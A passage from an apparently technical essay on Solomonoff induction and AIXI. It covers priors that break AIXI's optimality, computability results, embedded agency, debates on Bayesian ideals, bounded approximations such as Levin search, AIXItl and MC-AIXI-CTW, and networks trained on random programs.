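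The same trick can make AIXI worse than random guessing at predicting binary digits. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI sticks to a policy that gets every third digit right and earns ⅓, while random guessing earns ½. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, and AIXI succeeds at prediction when it maximizes only the next reward.

A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and reverses the agent's action wherever the key has a 1. Since all keys are equally likely, the percepts that AIXI expects don't depend on what it does, so every policy counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a time-limited variant of AIXI from acting at all.

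These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter show that if they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one. This is because, for any rival, some environment gives the policy higher rewards.

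The bad machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Requiring that the two machines can imitate each other with short programs isn't enough, because the dogmatic machine in the example needs only 4 extra bits to run the ordinary one, and the requirement doesn't determine which machine is the reference. So the results remove the proof that a typical AIXI would succeed, but they don't show that it would fail.

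BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds exploratory actions to AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it expects to lead to extremely large losses of reward. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap that no policy could escape, since no policy could do better from then on.

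### Answers that no program can confirm

A program can approach $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and adds $2^{-|p|}$ to its total whenever one of them finishes printing $x$. The total only rises, and it gets as close to $M(x)$ as one likes. But the program can never compute how much is missing, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$ later.

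A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so the current guess can move in either direction. Such a quantity is limit-computable. In symbols, a program $\phi$ returns a guess $\phi(x,k)$ after $k$ steps, and

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \phi(x,k) = f(x)$$

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare limit computation to an anytime method. Iterative deepening in chess is also an anytime method, but it finishes if the game is finite and the program has enough time, whereas a limit computation has no final step. Their table classifies four versions of the prior. The probabilities given by $M$ don't add up to 1, because some programs print a few digits and then nothing more. The rescaled versions make them add up to 1.

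| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next digits |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Approachable from below | Limit-computable |
| $M$, rescaled | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Only programs that print forever | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Only programs that print forever, rescaled | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

The proofs for the last two rows cover particular universal machines. None of the four versions is computable. To see why for $M$, suppose some program could calculate $M$'s predictions. A second program could then call the first and always print the digit to which $M$ gives the lower probability, or a 1 if the two are equal. If this second program has 100 bits, dominance requires $M$ to give the program's output a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, however many digits it prints. But $M$ gives each digit at most ½, so after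 101 digits the probability is at most $2^{-101}$, which is a contradiction.

A similar argument shows that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, an environment could run that program and give no reward until the agent chose a different action from the program's. AIXI would eventually learn that its own policy brings no reward there and would choose differently, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

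AIXI is harder to approximate than the predictions it relies on. One difficulty is that if two actions have looked equally good for a million years, a program still can't tell whether they are exactly equal or differ by a trillionth. The problem disappears if we accept any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. Under this definition, if AIXI must choose between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity of nothing, it takes the 0.01. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) replaces this definition with one that counts all rewards.

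Their results place agents in a hierarchy of difficulty. Quantities that a computer could approach only with an oracle rank above the limit-computable ones. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts. The table gives the lowest level at which they could place each agent.

| Agent | Best action | Action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
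|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | Needs a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, unlimited lifetime, original definition | Needs a stronger oracle | Needs a halting oracle |
| AIXI, unlimited lifetime, new definition | Needs a halting oracle | Limit-computable |

Strict calculative rationality therefore fails here. A program can keep revising its choice until it settles on one within $\varepsilon$ of the best, but it can never signal that it has settled. For some universal machines this holds even with $\varepsilon$ as large as 1/9. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful in practical research. That requirement seems too weak, because a limit computation gives no bound on how long it will take to reach a good answer.

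### Mathematics, and the agent's own place in the world

The definitions also assume that the predictor knows what each program prints, which it needs to know to update the weights. Even a computer that could wait forever would lack this knowledge. Consider a program that prints 0s while it looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and switches to 1s if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century and don't know whether it exists. The ideal predictor assigns this program a definite forecast for every future digit, which amounts to knowing the answer. This is called logical omniscience, and Bayes' rule can't supply it. A mathematician who proves a theorem changes her expectations without observing anything new about the world. Theories of betting on unproved mathematics are attempts to describe this kind of learning.

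The third gap is that AIXI is separate from the world it predicts. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study what they call embedded agency, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player acts on the game only through the controls, and nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, runs on hardware that its own actions can alter, and is much smaller than that world.

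Every "max" after the first in AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will still exist and work fully, so that it can make the best choice in that cycle. If a robot could sell half its memory for a reward, AIXI's rule would value the sale as though the robot would reason just as well afterwards. AIXI might give some weight to an environment program in which later actions stop having any effect, but no program in its set describes AIXI's own calculation getting worse.

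The set can't contain AIXI itself either, because all its members are semicomputable and AIXI isn't. If two AIXI agents met, each would face an environment that its hypotheses leave out, so the convergence theorem would not apply. A finite agent has a simpler version of this problem, because it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes its own memory along with everything else.

### Blockhead

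Many people accept all of this and still regard the ideal as a guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, holds that Bayesian probability theory explains the successes and failures of any approximation an agent might use. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo (2020) uses "strong Bayesianism" to mean the view that such an ideal should shape how we think about limited agents. He rejects this view but does not object to Bayesian statistics.

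His argument starts from Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which consists of a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table holds the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so for a million years Blockhead acts just like an ideal superintelligent agent. It would be a mistake to study Blockhead to understand advanced AI, partly because nobody could ever build it. A table for inputs of only 300 binary digits would need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows. More important for Ngo, Blockhead does nothing that resembles reasoning. He thinks the same is true of a Solomonoff predictor, which would simulate every logically possible universe and then look up which ones fit its observations.

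Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's expected score, measured from the first cycle. The agent in their proof is a small Blockhead. It stores AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles, where $k$ is large enough that later rewards contribute little to the score, and can act in any way afterwards. Such a table exists for each $k$, but no single program can fill in the tables for every $k$, because it would then be computing AIXI.

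So Ngo does not dispute that Blockhead matches the ideal perfectly for a million years. Like Simon, Ngo is asking about the procedure, and objects that we learn nothing from the match about how an agent gets its answers. Block had also used his machine to show that two systems can behave identically though only one is intelligent. The first version of the post, *against bayesianism*, criticised Block's argument, and Ngo withdrew the criticism after a commenter pointed this out.

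Ngo also doubts that people improve by trying to resemble the ideal. He imagines a literal-minded learner who copies its features one by one. An ideal Bayesian ignores old evidence because it has already drawn every conclusion that evidence supports. It considers every hypothesis, however far-fetched, holds probabilities to unlimited precision, and gains nothing from making predictions before the evidence arrives. A person who copied these features would reason worse. Similarly, the mail sorter's most accurate procedure was not its best program. One commenter replied that a sensible Bayesian would never advise the learner to do this, which is fair, but it means we need a criterion other than closeness to the ideal to decide which features are worth copying.

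### Carnot engines and useful fictions

A commenter on Ngo's post compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, a perfectly efficient heat engine. A good engine designer knows about the Carnot engine, even though writing its equations on the casing won't improve a car. Similarly, someone who understands optics can work out that a line only looks bent.

This reply defends a near match and treats the ideal as a limit against which to measure a shortfall. For a heat engine, that limit can be calculated from two temperatures. A Carnot engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 converts half of it into work, so a real engine running between those temperatures at 35 per cent efficiency can gain at most 15 percentage points. For Solomonoff induction, the limit depends on $K(\mu)$, which no general method computes, and on the choice of a machine, which nobody knows how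 to make. The analogy works much better for problems where someone can calculate the ideal answer. For example, Haque and colleagues used a chess tablebase to count Leela's mistakes one by one, even though a tablebase reasons no more than Blockhead does.

Another commenter argues, with some sarcasm, that if we can't learn from an operation that matches the real one only in the limit, we should also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics and floating-point arithmetic. Ngo answers that he knows no general rule for which idealisations are useful, and that we easily overrate the mathematics we have when we lack a tested model of something as complicated as intelligence. A third commenter suggests checking each case in practice, and notes that the matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in theory are too slow on real matrices. Checking each case is the right standard. Engineers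 know how large the error of a linear approximation is, but no one has a comparable figure for how far a finite reasoner is from Solomonoff induction.

The most modest defence of the Bayesian agent is that it is a useful fiction. Economists and political scientists model people as trying to make good decisions given their beliefs and preferences, and a commenter who works on conflict between AI systems says he would not know where to start without such models. Ngo accepts that they work in simple settings, where one can list the possible states, but he thinks that in complex settings most of the insight comes from studying how the agent actually thinks. He finds the phrase "boundedly rational" misleading too, and compares it to zoologists modelling all animals as infinitely large and then calling the real ones "boundedly sized".

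Treating an agent as if it ran Solomonoff induction can be useful even when the agent comes nowhere near doing so. The usefulness depends on the third reading of "as if", which here means that the modeller can't predict the agent's errors. The model stays useful until a study of the agent's procedure reveals a pattern in those errors, as happened with KataGo and ring-shaped groups of stones.

The model can also be useful when a system departs from it. One commenter was repairing a company's spelling and grammar checker and realised that part of it combined a prior with evidence, as Bayes' rule does. Two exponents in the formula should then have been equal, but they weren't. Looking for the reason, the commenter found that some of the test data had also been in the training data, so the unequal exponents had only appeared to help. The program worked better after the correction. A single anecdote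 can't settle the matter, and Ngo could reply that this one supports Bayesian statistics, which he never attacked.

### Law or tool

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* revived the dispute in 2025, arguing on mathematical grounds against the claim that Bayes' rule is a law every good method must approximate rather than one tool among others. *vae's shortform* sums up Yudkowsky's position in the same terms and traces the meaning of "ideal" to the Carnot engine, whose efficiency no other engine can exceed.

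The 2025 post denies that the Bayesian is unbeatable in this sense. Bayesian agents are guaranteed to be coherent, meaning that their beliefs fit together as probabilities and change by Bayes' rule. The author prefers consistency, meaning that beliefs approach the truth as data accumulate, and calibration, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Some non-Bayesian methods guarantee calibration even with little data, while a Bayesian with a poor prior may be badly calibrated for a long time.

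For example, suppose a quantity is 10 and a Bayesian starts out believing that it is 0, give or take 1. Each measurement has a typical error of 1. If the measurements average 10, the Bayesian's 95 per cent interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4 after one measurement and does not include 10 until after about 25. Anyone who knows how the prior was chosen can predict the direction of the error. If the argument is right, a method's distance from a coherent Bayesian does not measure how good the method is, so the argument counts against the third reading of "as if" as well as the second.

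A Bayesian commenter replies that such cases come from bad priors and artificial problems, and that Bayes' rule will survive as Newton's laws survived Einstein. The commenter sees AIXI as the simplest complete model of a Bayesian agent, to be refined where necessary. The commenter also argues that Bayesian thinking narrows the choice of methods, whereas a non-Bayesian estimator can be almost any function. A very vague prior, the commenter adds, reproduces standard methods such as least squares to any accuracy that matters. Another commenter suggests that Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods may both approximate an undiscovered law. The post's author accepts that Bayesian methods are often useful and denies only that other methods succeed by approximating them.

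Solomonoff induction meets half of the author's demands. The post warns that Bayesians can fail to reach the truth in problems with infinitely many dimensions. Solomonoff induction avoids this failure if the process is computable, because every program has some weight from the start and the convergence theorem applies. But its early forecasts may be badly calibrated. If a 100-bit program produces the digits by a fixed rule, dominance still allows 15 forecasts in a row that each give 99 per cent to the wrong digit, though it doesn't allow 16.

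## Bounded versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction and AIXI use infinitely many programs and put no limit on how long each one runs. A designer can restrict the programs to a certain length and stop each one after a certain number of steps. Some of the resulting methods run on ordinary computers, but those with the broadest guarantees would take longer than the age of the universe.

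### Levin search

Leonid Levin applied this idea to search problems in 1973. His method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the time, where $l(p)$ is its length in bits. It checks every output and stops at the first correct answer. If $p$ would find and check an answer in time $T$, the whole search takes at most $2^{l(p)}\,T$.

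Suppose a 20-bit program can factor a certain number in one second. Levin search takes at most $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days, even if nobody knew the program existed. If the program needs an hour for a larger number, the limit is about 120 years. The factor of a million stays the same however large the numbers become, so Levin search is optimal by the usual standard of computer science, which ignores constant factors. But for a 100-bit program the factor is $2^{100}$, and the limit for a one-second computation is about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

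In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) acknowledges that this notion of optimality completely ignores constant factors. He writes that people must have some efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in. Levin search also falls short of Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality, because the speed-up it would need to match a rival program doubles with each extra bit in that program's length.

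Hutter reduced the factor to 5 for problems with a precise specification. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching through all possible proofs for programs that provably give the right answer within a provable time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the current case, and the rest running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If it started from the van program that checks every route, it would eventually find a proof that the Held-Karp method returns the same route sooner. For 20 stops, it would take at most five times the method's seven minutes, plus the time to calculate the limit and find the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, finding it may take more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps, and the program that checks every route would finish long before then.

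### AIXItl

Hutter extended the approach to AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and gave a later account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The bounded agent, AIXItl, considers every agent program that has at most $l$ bits and runs for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program returns an action and an estimate of its own value, which is the expected future reward if that program stays in control. AIXItl performs the action with the highest estimate.

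A program could win every time by returning an enormous number, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. Let $w_k^p(h)$ be the estimate that program $p$ returns in cycle $k$ after history $h$, and let $V_k^p(h)$ be the future reward that AIXI's mixture $\xi$ predicts for it. The proof must establish that

$$w_k^p(h) \le V_k^p(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h$$

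A program can't compute $V_k^p$ exactly, but it can approximate it from below, as it can the universal prior $M(x)$. It can therefore stop at any time and return a lower bound.

The algorithm has five steps, of which the first two happen only once.

1. Write out every binary string of length $l_P$, read each as a proof in a fixed formal system, and keep every program that one of the proofs shows never to overestimate.
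2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If it doesn't answer within $t$ steps, set its estimate to 0.
4. Perform the action with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the next percept and go back to step 3.

In the earlier chess position, suppose the attack is worth 0.2, the queen trade 0.5 and a quiet pawn move 0.6. One program attacks and returns an estimate of 0.9, which fails the proof requirement because it is too high. A second program trades queens, returns 0.4 and passes. A third chooses the pawn move and also passes, but its estimate is only 0.3. AIXItl trades queens because 0.4 is the highest estimate that passes, so it misses the pawn move, which is the best of the three.

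Since there are about $2^l$ programs to run for $t$ steps each, one cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and $t$ is a million, a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> steps. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe, to choose a single action, and adding ten bits to $l$ would multiply that time by 1,024.

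The preparation takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If $l_P$ is 1,000, checking all the candidate proofs takes about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. But the code for AIXItl is very short, because it only has to describe the search.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Hutter proves that, after every possible history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. He concludes that, roughly speaking, if any computable program can solve the problems of artificial intelligence, AIXItl can too.

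The theorem ranks programs by their estimates, so it gives no guarantee against a program that acts well but can't justify its actions, like the one with the pawn move. Some programs may never overestimate but have no short proof that they don't. AIXItl can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

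The programs in the comparison are also about $2^l$ times faster than AIXItl. If the world paused until AIXItl finished computing, AIXItl would return an action at least as well justified as any of theirs. This guarantee resembles calculative rationality but is weaker, because the action need not be the one AIXI would choose.

Hutter first considered a simpler design, which applies AIXI's rule only to environment programs within length $l$ and time $t$. He rejected it because it is guaranteed only to do at least as well as agents that plan by brute force. In chess, it would do at least as well as any plain minimax program that takes $t$ steps per move, but such a program plays very badly.

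Hutter would have preferred an agent that itself takes only $t$ steps and still ranks at least as high as every other program with that limit, but he thought such an agent might not exist. This is consistent with Russell's argument that every finite machine has a best program, because Russell's program has the highest average score over a given set of environments, while Hutter's would have to match every rival after every possible history.

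### The speed prior

AIXItl treats a program that answers immediately the same as one that uses all its $t$ steps. MacFie (2017) argues in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that a theory of reasoning under limits must specify how to trade quality against the amount of computation, and that an incomputable prior can't be the right tradeoff. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) is a computable alternative that gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to run.

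Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, with a variant of their own, $S_{Kt}$. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, then

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x) \asymp \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sums run over all programs that print $x$, and $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor. Suppose two programs print the same data.

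| Prior | 10 bits, 2<sup>20</sup> steps | 20 bits, 2<sup>8</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's $M$ | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup> |
| $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | 2<sup>−40</sup> | 2<sup>−48</sup> |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 2<sup>−30</sup> | 2<sup>−28</sup> |

Under $S_{Kt}$, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so the longer but faster program has four times the weight of the shorter, slower one. Under Schmidhuber's prior, every bit counts twice, so the shorter program still has more weight. Speed priors therefore differ in how heavily they penalize length relative to running time.

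Penalizing running time reduces accuracy only slightly when a fast process generates the data. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ digits in $n^2$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}$ gives those digits a probability of at least $2^{-100}/n^2$. A predictor that always picks the likelier digit is wrong only when the true digit had a probability of ½ or less, so it makes at most $100 + 2\log_2 n$ errors. For the first million digits, the bound is 139 errors, compared with 100 for Solomonoff induction. But if the program takes $2^n$ steps, the bound is $100 + n$, which exceeds the number of digits and so guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues also bound the extra errors when the data are partly random, provided that a fast program can estimate the probabilities.

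Neither prior is practical to compute. The known methods take exponential time for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. Filan and colleagues prove that no method can compute either in polynomial time on all data. Computing $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ takes only polynomial time on digits that a fast program produces, but they leave open how well it predicts random sequences.

### An agent that learns small games

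*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of AIXI that runs on a desktop computer. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context-tree weighting (CTW) to predict and Monte Carlo tree search to plan.

In CTW, each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A small tree might distinguish three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 10, or the last two were 00. The tree keeps separate counts of the zeros and ones that followed each case. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the predicted probability of a 1 is $(b + ½)/(a + b + 1)$, so three ones and one zero give 0.7. As in Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit in a tree's code halves its weight. If the maximum tree depth is three bits or more, the example tree has a 5-bit code and a weight of 1/32.

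There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. CTW calculates the exact weighted average of all their predictions without listing them. For each recent context $s$, it stores one probability for all the bits that have followed it:

$$P_s = \tfrac{1}{2} K_s + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{0s} P_{1s}$$

Here $K_s$ is the probability from a single pair of counts, and $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ are the probabilities for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. At the maximum depth, $P_s$ is $K_s$. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest data, so with trees up to 96 bits deep the program updates 97 entries instead of going through every possible tree, of which there are too many to list.

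The agent plans by sampling possible futures from this model. In each simulation, it first chooses actions by a rule much like AlphaZero's, then chooses them at random up to a fixed horizon. The Pac-Man test had four actions, 24-bit percepts and a horizon of four moves. AIXI's full sum would cover up to 2<sup>104</sup> futures in this test (about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>), whereas the agent sampled 500 while it was learning.

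Veness and colleagues tested it on eight small problems without giving it the rules. It did at least as well as two earlier learning programs on all of them, and with enough experience and search it came close to the best possible play. The table shows four of the eight. The simpler planner in the last column uses the same learned model but chooses only the first action carefully and fills in the rest at random.

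| Problem | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent reached the best possible average, 0.25 per round. The opponent repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to play paper after each loss to beat the repeated rock. The scissors rounds average zero, and the paper rounds, which make up a quarter of the total, are certain wins. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against perfect play, and the agent's result matches that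 after rounding.

Planning mattered most in the extended tiger problem, where a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing, so it has to find a sequence of several actions before it earns anything.

The Pac-Man test was much harder. The maze has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states, and the agent detects only the adjacent walls, the ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. Nobody knows the best strategy for this version of the game, so the agent's performance can't be compared with it.

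Each cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits to record, so trees 96 bits deep cover fewer than four moves. The agent also planned only four moves ahead, so in an empty corridor it had little information for choosing a move. A version of Solomonoff's convergence bound holds here, with the length of a tree's code in place of $K(\mu)$ and an extra term for learning the probabilities. The bound is useful only if some tree in the set predicts the environment well. Veness and colleagues don't expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

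They also had to give up AIXI's way of exploring. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when the information gained is worth more than the reward given up, but this benefit often appears only after many moves, further ahead than their agent could plan. So their agent explored at random, less and less often as it gained experience.

### Networks trained on random programs

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, but it is easy to sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording the output. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict each next symbol in such samples, which are the outputs of random programs. Training used the logarithmic score, which is best on average when the forecasts match the distribution that produced the data. So with unlimited data, a large enough network and a perfect training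 method, the network would learn to make Solomonoff's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

Some programs never stop, so the sampler limits each program's length, number of steps and output length. The samples approach Solomonoff's prior as these limits rise. Any fixed step limit excludes patterns that take too long to compute, so it acts as a crude speed prior.

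Choosing programs by coin flips also produces many uninteresting ones. Changing the odds of different instructions gave 137 times as many interesting programs, and Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the new distribution is still universal. It is the prior of some other universal machine, so a designer who chooses a sampler also chooses a machine.

Nobody can compare a network with Solomonoff induction directly, because the correct predictions are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also trained networks on data from random trees of the kind CTW uses, for which CTW makes the ideal Bayesian predictions. They tested the networks on 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, from trees up to 24 bits deep. The largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) performed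 as well as CTW. The LSTMs also kept their accuracy on sequences of 1,024 bits.

The networks came very close to the ideal on a problem that CTW already solves exactly and with little computation. This is good evidence that training can produce something equivalent to averaging over a huge set of hypotheses, but it doesn't show how close the networks trained on random programs came to Solomonoff induction. The evidence about those networks is indirect. Larger ones did better, and large transformers could apply what they had learned to other tasks.

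In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tried the approach on real data. His generator passes a string of random characters through neural networks with random weights. The output is partly predictable because characters and patterns recur. He justifies the method with a theorem that a mixture of all the models in a class gives any data at least as much probability as each model does, up to a constant factor. Passing the output through further random networks can enlarge the class, which for suitable networks approaches the set of all computable distributions.

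Bloem trained a transformer on this output and tested it, without further training, on six simple datasets, including ordinary language and computer code. A predictor that gives every character equal probability scores 8 bits per character, and the transformer did better than that on every dataset. On some it also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five earlier ones using counts from the same text. Larger transformers did better. When Bloem trained the network further on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than one trained from scratch.

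The Markov model still outperformed the transformer on other datasets. Some of these came from artificial generators that Bloem designed so that a better predictor exists, which means the transformer clearly fell short of the ideal on them. Nobody knows the best possible score for ordinary language.

Researchers have since begun to search for useful programs instead of relying on chance. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs for a universal machine much like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and the learner trains on the bytes those programs print. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) starts from a hand-written Python program that combines earlier ways of producing artificial data, then searches for a program whose output best prepares a transformer for a chosen dataset. This second method sets the prior after seeing the problem, so it is closer to the mail sorter,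 whose designer looked for the best program for a known flow of letters.

The convergence theorem does not apply to any of these networks. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the theorem covers the ideal predictor and doesn't automatically extend to transformers, which learn a finite set of calculations instead of averaging over programs.

### Whether an enormous computer would close the gap

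In a discussion that grew out of Ngo's essay on strong Bayesianism, Jameson Quinn and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of this ingenuity would still matter on an enormous but finite computer. Quinn accepted that with infinite computing power nothing could beat Solomonoff induction followed by the choice with the highest expected utility. But even on a computer that performed a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) operations a second, Quinn would rather use sampling, simulate only the parts of the world that affect the next observation, and divide the computer's time sensibly between methods than run every program in turn. Quinn thought these techniques looked more like intelligence than naive Solomonoff induction does.

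The argument depends on the order in which we compare things. Let $V(A, X)$ be the value of running program $A$ with $X$ steps of computation. Even if

$$\lim_{X \to \infty} V(A, X) \ge V(B, Y) \quad \text{for every program } B \text{ and every finite } Y$$

it doesn't follow that $V(A, X) \ge V(B, X)$ for any particular $X$. AIXItl illustrates this. With $t \cdot 2^{100}$ steps per cycle, it has a guarantee against programs that use $t$ steps, but none against a program that uses the whole $t \cdot 2^{100}$.

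Another commenter objected that a strict comparison at equal $X$ gives an advantage to trivial tricks, such as calling a built-in matrix multiplication function that runs twice as fast as anything a programmer could write. The commenter suggested treating two programs as equal if each can match the other with only polynomially more computation. Quinn agreed, and expected a real difference in intelligence to require at least exponentially more computation. Under this test, how AIXItl compares with its rivals depends on $l$. If $l$ stays at 100, the factor $2^{100}$ is a constant and doesn't matter under the test. The factor becomes exponential if rival programs are allowed to grow longer as computers grow larger.

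Yudkowsky thought that Quinn's claim was false for a large enough computer. He imagined one the size of Graham's number, which is far larger than a googolplex, and argued that naive induction with a cut-off would then give practically the same results as the ideal. Such a computer could include our whole universe among its hypotheses, so sampling would be unnecessary. His argument holds up arithmetically, since even if a description of the universe took $10^{90}$ bits, there would be about $10^{3 \times 10^{89}}$ programs of that length, far fewer than a googolplex, which is $10^{10^{100}}$. However, more computing power wouldn't correct a badly chosen universal machine, because the ideal has the same fault.

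Yudkowsky made one exception, for worlds that contain other agents of equal size. Suppose the computer divides its steps among $2^l$ programs and runs each for $t$ steps. A rival with an identical computer can spend all its steps on a single program, which then runs longer than any of the first computer's hypotheses. If the first computer has to predict a binary digit that the rival chooses, the rival might be able to use shortcuts like Quinn's to work out the forecast in time and choose the other digit. The first computer would then be wrong in every round, while flipping a coin would be right half the time.

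As Yudkowsky noted, ideal Solomonoff induction has the same difficulty with a rival of its own size. Quinn still found the exception too important to ignore, because anyone who supposes that one such computer exists should consider that there may be others. The exception matters more for a trader in a financial market, who may have several opponents able to buy the same computers, than for a weather forecaster, who has no opponent trying to make the forecast wrong.

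## Bets on distant digits of pi, for agents that do not know all of mathematics

A bet on arithmetic can exhaust an agent's computing power, even without a rival that has an identical computer. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a sure 0.6 or bet on the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then take whichever option pays more. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has found a way to guess the $n$th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, 10<sup>100</sup> steps take about 3 × 10<sup>74</sup> years.

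Most people would take the 0.6, because they think the digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, which makes the bet worth 0.5. This seems right, but the digit isn't random, and the ordinary rules of probability don't allow an agent to treat it as if it were.

### Why the rules exclude doubt about arithmetic

An agent can learn a distant digit of pi without observing anything new, just as a mathematician can prove a theorem, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover this kind of learning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability can't represent doubt about the digit.

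Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If a statement $A$ implies a statement $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$, because $B$ holds in every case where $A$ does. If $\phi$ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then also be certain of $\phi$. If $\phi$ is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of 0. A probability of 0.1 therefore breaks the rules whether $\phi$ is true or false, and a Bayesian cannot drop logical omniscience while keeping everything else.

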